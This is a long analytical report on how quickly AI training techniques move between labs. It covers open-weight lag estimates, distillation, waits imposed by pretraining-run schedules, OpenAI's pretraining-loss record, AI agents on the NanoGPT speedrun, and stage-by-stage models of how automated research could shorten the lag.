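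Tests of particular skills mostly give longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Zhipu's GLM-5.3. A British government institute found a gap of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

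Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune more heavily for the public ones.

### Why a capability gap is not an adoption lag

A lab can catch up with a stronger model without learning the technique behind it by training on that model's answers, which developers loosely call distillation. A four-month gap in capability therefore doesn't mean that a technique takes four months to get from a closed lab to an open one. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1, with no reinforcement learning of its own. The method has limits, since a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%.

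Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens. It guesses that distillation, or training on another model's answers, can make up for having several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It also doubts that a lab could skip reinforcement learning altogether and still get a model that reasons well in many settings.

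The time between two releases is also a poor measure of copying when the labs reached the same idea separately, because it partly reflects when each lab started and how much effort it made. DeepSeek had GRPO before OpenAI released o1, and DeepMind had begun work on Gopher's predecessors before GPT-3.

Differences in compute could produce the whole gap even if every lab used the same techniques. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold each year. At those rates, a lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute would reach the same capability seven to ten months later. The measured gap is shorter, perhaps because of distillation.

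That calculation depends heavily on the estimated annual fall. An older estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is only threefold, which would make the delay about two years. The 16- to 60-fold figures may also include some of the benefit of distillation, so they don't isolate the effect of compute.

Labs that copy a recipe still have to test it. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, even though they can study other labs' published work. Open releases also leave out a lot. Mozilla examined 16 notable ones and found that none included the full data recipe.

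The gap also depends on what companies choose to release. If a closed lab keeps its best model internal, the gap looks smaller than it is. If a strong lab starts publishing its weights, the gap shrinks immediately, before any rival has learned anything.

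## How the timing of pretraining runs delays new techniques, 2020 to 2026

A lab that has copied a technique, tested it and written the code may still have to wait months to use it. Most changes to how a model learns have to be in place when a pretraining run starts, and labs can't afford to start large runs often. If a lab starts one a year, a technique waits six months on average. Training and release work then add several months before anyone outside the lab can use the result.

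### What has to wait and what doesn't

Training fits every parameter to the rest of the network, so changing the architecture partway through a run can damage the model. Suppose a model has learned a separate vector for each position in a text, and its engineers switch to rotary embeddings halfway through the run. The query and key weights have adapted to the old vectors, so every attention score changes and the loss jumps. More training could repair some of the damage, but it takes compute, and the model may still end up worse than one that had rotary embeddings from the start. Switching optimizers causes a milder version of this problem, as Moonshot found when it fine-tuned AdamW-pretrained models with Muon.

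Other kinds of change can enter during the run or after it:

| Change | Example | Earliest point of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact speedup | FlashAttention | any time, even in a model already serving users |
| Data mix or text length | Llama 3 | later phases of the same run |
| Conversion of finished weights | grouped-query attention, DeepSeek Sparse Attention | after pretraining, with some extra training |
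| Later training stage | reinforcement learning for reasoning | after pretraining |
| New architecture or optimizer | SwiGLU, Muon | usually the next run |

Meta adjusted Llama 3's data mix during pretraining. Near the end of the run, it also increased the length of text the model could handle from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages. Converting an existing model to use a new technique takes longer than changes like these but can still be faster than waiting for a new run, as Moonshot's conversion of Kimi K3 was.

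Developers have avoided waiting for the next pretraining run mainly by adding new techniques in later training stages. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, most OpenAI models are modifications of one another, built on a few base models (models that have finished only pretraining) such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI began adding reasoning training to its base models around 2023 or 2024. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

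### The average wait

Suppose a lab starts a run every $T$ months, and a technique is equally likely to become ready at any time between two starts. A technique that is ready just before a start waits almost no time, and one that just misses it waits almost $T$ months. The mean wait is therefore $T/2$. If the run lasts $R$ months and release work takes $P$ months, the average time from a ready technique to a public model is

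$$\frac{T}{2} + R + P.$$

For yearly starts, a three-month run and two months of release work, that is 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 months.

Uneven gaps make the average longer. If gaps of 6 and 18 months alternate, there is still one start a year on average, but three quarters of techniques become ready during a long gap and wait nine months on average. The other quarter wait three months. The mean is $0.75 \times 9 + 0.25 \times 3 = 7.5$ months, which raises the total from 11 months to 12.5. For any series of gaps $T_1, T_2, \dots$, the mean wait is

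$$W = \frac{\sum_i T_i^2}{2\sum_i T_i}.$$

Labs rarely publish the dates on which runs start, but the gaps between major releases give a rough idea:

| Developer | Models | Gaps (months) | Half the average gap | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V2, V3, V4 | 7, 16 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Meta | LLaMA, Llama 2, Llama 3 405B, Llama 4 | 5, 12, 9 | 4.3 | 4.8 |

The formula assumes that techniques become ready independently of the schedule. In practice, researchers hurry to meet a deadline, and a lab can postpone a run for a technique it badly wants, both of which shorten the wait. If the lab freezes changes two months before a start, techniques that become ready during the freeze have to wait for the following start, which adds two months to the average wait. Failed runs also lengthen the wait. If one yearly run in four fails and its techniques have to wait for the next, the average wait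 grows by $12 \times 0.25/0.75$, or four months, though the increase is smaller if the lab can restart sooner.

Faster testing helps a particular technique only if the technique is ready in time for an earlier pretraining run. Averaged over many techniques, each month saved before the run shortens the lag by a month. For example, if runs start once a year, finishing tests three months sooner gives a technique a one-in-four chance of making an earlier run. Making that run saves 12 months, so the average saving is three months.

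A lab could also start two runs a year instead of one, which would cut the mean wait from six months to three. But if the lab has the same number of chips and was already using them all year, each run would get half the compute.

### How long a run lasts

Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 frontier language models released since 2020. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

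This growth can't continue indefinitely, because a lab that starts a run early commits itself to older chips and algorithms. Suppose a model has to be finished by a fixed date. A run of length $L$ has to start $L$ earlier, and if chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate $g$, its effective compute is proportional to

$$L\,e^{-gL}.$$

This is largest when $L = 1/g$. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms improve threefold and chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. That makes $g = \ln(3 \times 1.35)$, or about 1.40 a year, so the longest worthwhile run is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty about the rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

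A lab has little reason to train all the way to that limit. By the same formula, a four-month run gets about 80% of the maximum effective compute with less than half the chip time. Faster research would also lower the limit. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the longest worthwhile run would be 4.6 months.

Epoch AI projects that run lengths will reach the limit around May 2027, with a confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the trend has held, a frontier model released in December 2026 trained for about 7.5 months, which would raise the total given above from 11 months to 15.5.

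The documented runs are much shorter. The largest LLaMA model took 21 days in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 took 54 days, or 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips. Llama 3 405B needed about 67 days of uninterrupted computing, based on Meta's figures of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> total operations and roughly 400 trillion operations per second on each of 16,384 processors. These runs may not be typical of those at closed labs, which publish less.

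The period between pretraining and release varies even more. DeepSeek-V3's training stages after pretraining used under 5% of its total chip time, while DeepMind held Gopher back for a year after training it.

Preparing for a pretraining run can take far longer than the run itself. OpenAI's researchers have said that they began work on GPT-4.5 about two years before its release in February 2025 and tested planned changes in large trial runs. A technique published shortly before the final run would have had to replace something they had already tested.

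### OpenAI's loss record

Until late 2026, outsiders couldn't tell whether the timing of runs affected a closed lab's progress. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. He acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but argues that labs urgently need a shared measure on which to base safety standards.

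The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the usual pretraining loss, and lower values are better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the three terms are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61, and the log-perplexity is 0.84.

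OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

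METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted. METR's range is four to ten, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

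During the early period of slow decline, loss dropped sharply once and then levelled off. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, while a fall of 0.022 a year from late 2022 to February 2026 adds up to only 0.07. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5 was an exception because it was a larger model. Its loss was about the same as GPT-5.5's, so part of the fall in 2026 only returned loss to a level that OpenAI had reached in February 2025.

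Some of the plateau may come from how loss is measured. Loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model with GPT-4's ability would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, which would hide a real improvement of 0.05. Mowshowitz reports this concern, and also that OpenAI's test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the graph is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. The 2024 change in tokens can't by itself explain a fall that began in 2026.

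### Two years of research in one run?

On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the timing of runs explains most of the jump. gw says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It then fixed its problems in a model internally named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had more computing power than its earlier runs had used, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession. gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for one of the largest runs, since outsiders usually estimate that these take three to four months.

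If pretraining runs are 24 months apart, techniques published at a steady rate wait 12 months on average, then all enter the same model. The loss could therefore stay flat for two years and then drop suddenly without research speeding up.

The loss fell by 0.15 in the 44 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the 0.76 that OpenAI reported in November 2026. That averages about 0.04 a year, which is a rough estimate of the underlying pace. It is nearly twice METR's early slope but only about a quarter of its later one. Part of the decline came from extra compute rather than research.

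gw presents this as the null hypothesis to beat, not as a certainty, and criticises METR for leaving it out of its report. It is a good null hypothesis, because it needs only ordinary research and a known kind of delay. GPT-4.5 fits it awkwardly, though. OpenAI did complete one much larger run during the two supposedly barren years, and could have put whatever was ready into it. Much of the evidence is also circumstantial, including the guess about which model used which pretraining run.

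Alternatively, research itself may have become faster, perhaps with help from AI. Mowshowitz takes the record as further evidence that progress is accelerating. Pachocki forecasts, according to overfeed.news, that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The bend in the graph came earlier, so the forecast gives little support to the idea that such advances caused it.

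If the fall in loss comes from a backlog, it should slow when the stored ideas and spare compute run out, because a backlog can enter a model only once. If the pace of research has increased lastingly, the fall should continue. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, the loss would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the 2026 rate, but in almost three years at the earlier rate.

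Anthropic's losses offer a partial test, since another lab's failed runs shouldn't affect them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR finds that this loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, possibly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That difference is what one would expect if only OpenAI had a backlog. Any acceleration at Anthropic would need another explanation, such as faster research or more compute. The labs used different test data, so their curves can't be compared point by point.

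### Why capability scores show no matching jump

ECI and METR's MCI, two indexes that combine many benchmarks of finished models, show no break in early 2026, though a sudden improvement in base models at that time might be expected to produce one. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example when they reason at length before answering. This skill raises benchmark scores, but pretraining loss doesn't measure it.

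Under this hypothesis, OpenAI's models improved mainly at using output tokens in some periods and mainly at predicting text in others. The capability indexes combine both kinds of progress, so they could rise steadily while the source of the gains changed. GPT-4o and o3 fit this pattern, and so does Kaplan's observation, also reported by Techkoll, that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability scores but barely changed the loss.

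Techniques for the later stages of training therefore kept reaching users during OpenAI's plateau, while improvements to pretraining had little visible effect. A long wait for the next pretraining run can delay individual techniques by a year or more without slowing the overall rise in capability, if researchers can improve something else in the meantime.

Even a training stage that comes after pretraining can take a long time to deliver its full benefit. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with comments through late 2026), the blogger nostalgebraist looks at each lab's ECI scores separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both increases. The data are sparse and noisy, but if this is right, Anthropic took about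 a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit, even though it released its first reasoning model only five months after OpenAI's o1.

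## What AI agents have done of the work of adopting techniques, 2025 and 2026

Before a technique is ready for a training run, someone has to hear of it, write the code and test it. AI agents, in which a language model writes code, runs it and acts on the results, can now do much of that work on small models. In mid-2025 the best agents recovered less than half of a series of known speedups, even when given pseudocode for each one. By August 2026 an agent without internet access had closed four fifths of the gap between a tuned baseline and the human record in a similar contest. Nearly all the public evidence comes from models thousands of times smaller than frontier ones.

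### The NanoGPT speedrun as a record of adoption

Much of this evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Muon first appeared. Entrants train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 processors until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28, and the shortest time wins. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The code for each record is public, so anyone can see what changed.

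A researcher went through the records with the help of an AI model and sorted them by where each idea came from:

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | FlashAttention-3 | 6.7× |
| Adapted with significant changes | skip connections from an image network | 3.0× |
| Invented for the speedrun | Muon | 1.6× |

The three factors multiply to about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for 55% of the gain and adapted ones for another 32%, so most of the speedrun's gain has come from adopting existing ideas. Nineteen of the first 20 records used existing ideas, including rotary embeddings and query-key normalization. Since January 2025, a third of the records have been inventions. Distinguishing adaptations from inventions takes judgement, and the list leaves out failed attempts.

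Two frequent entrants estimated how long they had spent on six of their records. One required changing a single line, based on an existing paper, and took about five hours. Another was a direct port of a published method and took about 16 hours. In both cases, they spent nearly all the time on tuning rather than reading or coding.

Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent merged several steps of the loss calculation into a single kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor), and another improved a kernel's use of memory. A third found that compiled code had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. None of the four ideas was deep, but many records set by people alone in the same period were no deeper. Public information doesn't show how much the people steered the agents or how many attempts failed.

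### From a description to working code

In the speedrun, integration means turning an idea into code that works with everything already in the training script. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested this at Meta with 19 tasks. Each task gives an agent the code for one record and asks it to match the next. The score is the fraction of the speedup recovered:

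$$\text{FSR} = \frac{t_i - t'_{i+1}}{t_i - t_{i+1}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the training time of the starting record, $t_{i+1}$ is that of the next record, and $t'_{i+1}$ is the agent's time. If people had cut the time from 300 seconds to 250 and the agent cut it to 280, the agent would score 40%. Each agent had 20 attempts of up to an hour each.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. OpenAI's o3-mini generally did best with hints. Its scores depended on the kind of hint and on which of five search methods organised its attempts:

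| Hint | Speedup recovered by o3-mini |
|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| Description in prose | 16–26% |
| Short paper | 12–25% |
| All three | 24–46% |

Of these hints, the short paper is the most similar to what a lab has when it reads about a new technique, and it helped o3-mini least. Pseudocode helped more, presumably because it had already broken the idea into steps. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it wrote faulty code when it attempted complicated changes.

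Errors also accumulated in one experiment where o3-mini had to build on its own earlier code instead of starting each task from the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. An agent whose errors accumulated this way would soon be useless in a frontier lab's code, which combines dozens of techniques.

The other two models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so all these results are for agents from the first half of 2025. Models have become much better at programming since then, so the percentages are best treated as minimums for current agents. Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, but lines of code don't measure how much sooner a technique was working.

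Exact speedups suit agents particularly well, because a program can check the output of a new kernel and time it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has a language model propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also made one implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster. A later system, TTT-Discover, has also produced faster kernels.

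The Gemini kernel is the clearest public case of an AI system's code speeding up frontier training. AlphaEvolve improved Google's own code rather than adopting someone else's technique, but rewriting FlashAttention for each new chip is similar work.

### Knowing what is already published

Tests of agents on the speedrun can be contaminated, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could both name specific improvements from past records. When Opus 4.7 started from a record from November 2024, it proposed applying "known speedrun improvements" and named one from a later record.

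A model that has absorbed the literature has already learned about techniques published before its training data ends. This spoils a test of invention but helps with adoption, because those techniques need no further time to reach the model. The model still has to recognise when they are worth using.

Newer techniques were much harder for the 2025 agents. FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing fast attention code, came out in August 2024, and a human entrant soon got a 30% speedup in the speedrun, essentially just by switching to it. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the training data for R1 and o3-mini was too old to cover the tool, so they added its documentation and examples to the prompt. This didn't help either model, as the share of the speedup recovered fell from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for R1.

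### Telling a gain from noise

The most detailed evidence on verification is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026. The company ran agents 153 times with 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time, and so rewards better optimizers and not faster code. The agents had no internet access. They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. The human record was 2,600 steps, though the contest had not yet formally accepted it. These are the best results for five of the models:

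| Model | Developer | Steps | Share of the gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so the ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too small to show which is better. Fable 5's lead of nearly 200 steps is less likely to be due to chance, although Fable 5 also ran for longer. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one, which makes the results look better than those of a typical run.

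To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times from fixed random seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. The margin below 3.28 leaves about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, which implies that the losses of single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0013. An agent that tries each idea only once will therefore keep some useless changes and discard some good ones.

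The models mostly found the same ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models gave up on a technique after one poor run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice missed out on a useful normalization step because of its own scaling errors. Stronger models repeated borderline tests with three seeds and ran all eight only when success looked likely enough to justify it. After each change, they tested whether older components still helped by removing them. They also retried ideas that had failed before. Opus 5 set one of its records by retuning $\beta_2$, an averaging constant, after the rest of the recipe had changed.

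Prime Intellect's instructions slightly overstated the amount of noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself. In 42, it also found that repeating a training run with the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on one seed can reveal smaller gains with the same amount of compute.

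Some agents also ran tests that took little computing before training anything. Kimi K3 simulated the Newton–Schulz iteration in the Muon optimizer and found coefficients that brought every singular value to within 0.1% of 1, while the standard coefficients left them between 0.68 and 1.13. Only a training run could show whether the new coefficients improved the loss. They gave a slightly higher loss than the standard ones (3.289, against 3.287), and Kimi K3 dropped them.

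None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. This disappointed Prime Intellect, which was looking for research ability, but adopting techniques doesn't require inventing them. The runs suggest that a strong agent can combine known ideas into a good recipe and check that they work together. They can't show how much of this the models remembered from earlier speedruns.

Agents have gained much less when they start close to the record. In an experiment that Prime Intellect cites, METR ran six agents on the timed speedrun, starting from the March 2026 record, each for up to five days and $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when researchers repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. People had been spending roughly 16 hours on each 1%, so these gains were equivalent to about three and two working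 days, respectively.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' changes, but thought most were adjustments to settings and of little use for other models. Some changes were too specific to the contest, such as stopping training at the first check where the loss reached the target. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper agents alone would not have saved much.

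The starting point probably explains much of the contrast with Fable 5, which began far behind the record and had many known improvements left to find. Fable 5 is also a newer model. But a low starting point isn't always enough for agents to make large gains. In NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology, agents had 2.7 days without internet access and recovered less than a tenth of five months of human progress.

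### From small models to frontier labs

A speedrun takes less than two minutes, so an agent can try hundreds of versions. But DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about 14 million times as much chip time as the March 2026 speedrun record. Even the Muon optimizer needed fixes before it worked well in large models, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from the speedrun would be used in real model training. No public test has had an agent take a published change to how models learn all the way into a frontier pretraining run.

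Evidence from inside the labs is broader but less specific. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI has sped up the company's research. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included.

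Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

The share due to AI is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that increase separately reduces AI's share to under half. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall pace would require researchers to work about ten times as fast, partly because their experiments still need compute. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain,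 though staff at Anthropic informally report a roughly twelvefold speedup. None of these estimates separates adopting published techniques from inventing new ones, so they don't show how much any adoption lag has shrunk.

Agents do worse at work that has no automatic check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest capability update, includes a task in which models design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Verification at a frontier lab takes similar judgement, because someone has to choose which papers are worth testing and design tests that would catch damage the loss doesn't reveal, as with sigmoid attention.

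The labs' own tasks also seem to be harder for agents than benchmarks are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates from benchmark scores the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, and compares it with internal data from the companies. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed on its own work and 41 times what Google observed. Even so, agents that manage only short tasks could take over much of the early testing. The speedrun entrant who adapted a published method in five hours spent nearly all of that time adjusting settings and rerunning the code.

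## How far automated researchers could shorten the lag

If AI agents sped up the human work of adopting a technique tenfold, a typical lag might shrink by less than a third, because most of the lag is spent on computation and waiting. To shorten it much further, labs would have to train new models more often and finish each run sooner. Researchers disagree about how much AI could help with that and whether a shortage of chips would hinder it.

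### A lag of 22 months, stage by stage

If the stages of a lag follow one another, its new length is the sum of the old stages, each divided by its own speedup:

$$L = \sum_i \frac{T_i}{s_i}$$

Here $T_i$ is the original length of stage $i$, and $s_i$ is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose an architecture change takes 22 months to reach a public frontier model. The figures below are invented, but the lengths of the last three stages fit a lab that starts one large run a year.

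| Stage | Human work (months) | Machine time or waiting (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing of the technique and deciding to test it | 3 | 0 |
| Small trials | 1 | 1 |
| Large trials | 1 | 3 |
| Writing production code | 2 | 0 |
| Waiting for the next pretraining run | 0 | 6 |
| Pretraining run | 0 | 3 |
| Later training and release testing | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 15 |

If automated researchers did the human work ten times as fast, it would take 0.7 months instead of 7, and the whole lag would fall from 22 months to 15.7. If they did it instantly, the lag would be 15 months, only three weeks shorter.

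*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the same reasoning to science in general, using Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a fraction $f$ of the work goes $S$ times as fast, the whole goes $1/(1-f+f/S)$ times as fast. In the example, the human work is the fraction $f = 7/22$, so a tenfold speedup of that work makes the whole process 1.4 times as fast, and no speedup of it can make the process more than 1.47 times as fast.

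If the lab starts a run every three months instead of every twelve, the average wait falls from 6 months to 1.5. If each run also takes one month instead of three, the lag falls to 9.2 months with the faster human work, or 15.5 months without it. The shorter wait and run therefore save about as much time as the tenfold speedup does.

Four one-month training runs a year occupy the chips for four months instead of three, and each run gets only a third as much compute as a three-month run. Training therefore has to become three times as efficient to produce an equally good model.

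Speeding up human work shortens the lag by a larger share when a lab can add the technique after pretraining. Without the wait for a pretraining run and the run itself, the technique in the example would take 13 months, and doing the human work ten times faster would cut that to 6.7 months. The lag could shrink by an even larger share for a technique like FlashAttention, which needs far less testing because it computes attention faster without approximating it.

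Amdahl's law assumes that a lab can't make up for a slow task by doing more of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes this. If AI can do a share $a$ of research tasks and people must do the rest, unlimited AI work multiplies research output by at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)^{1/(1-\sigma)}},$$

where $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task can replace work on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 10 when $\sigma$ is 0, which is Amdahl's law, and 100 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. A lab that can replace some trials with careful thought therefore has more to gain from AI than the stage arithmetic suggests.

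### Which stages could shrink

Agents already do much of the coding. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. In some situations, AI systems also predict better than experts which research ideas will work, which could help a lab decide what to test.

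Automated researchers would also speed up small trials, until compute became the limit. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They said that small experiments mostly take coding time, so a lab with faster coders could run many more of them. But one researcher said that experiments were already queuing for compute. Agents that prepared trials ten times as fast would lengthen that queue if the lab got no more chips.

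*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, so a lab can't free many chips for experiments by shrinking its final runs. It predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less with new architectures. If so, agents would widen the existing difference in lag between speedups that leave a model's outputs unchanged and changes to how models learn. But speedups also run out sooner, because a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

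In large trials and pretraining runs, each step starts from the result of the one before. A run of 500,000 steps at five seconds each takes 29 days, and adding researchers doesn't shorten it. More chips can shorten each step until the chips spend too much time exchanging data. Larger batches can reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size the extra text adds little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists obstacles that benchmarks of AI research don't capture, including the long time it takes to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model.

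How long release testing takes depends partly on what a lab or government decides. Agents could run many of the tests faster, but DeepMind kept Gopher unpublished for a year after training it, and faster testing would not have shortened that delay. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before a lab uses a new model internally, or limiting how much capabilities may rise within a given period. Such rules would deliberately lengthen some lags to give people time to find problems.

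### Davidson's retraining model

In a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made two quite different estimates of how much the need for new training runs would slow progress once AI had fully automated AI research.

In the gradual case, automated researchers improve the software, use it to train a new model, and start again. Davidson guesses that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or above ten. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the lab also has to halve its training time. It can do that with one more doubling in efficiency, by training an equally capable model on half the compute instead of a better model on the same compute. The lab then needs six doublings instead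 of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If it needed only one doubling without retraining, it would need two with retraining, and acceleration would take twice as long.

The same trade applies to the 22-month example. Cutting the run from three months to one uses up a threefold gain in efficiency, which takes a year at the threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI has used. If research went ten times as fast, that gain would take about five weeks.

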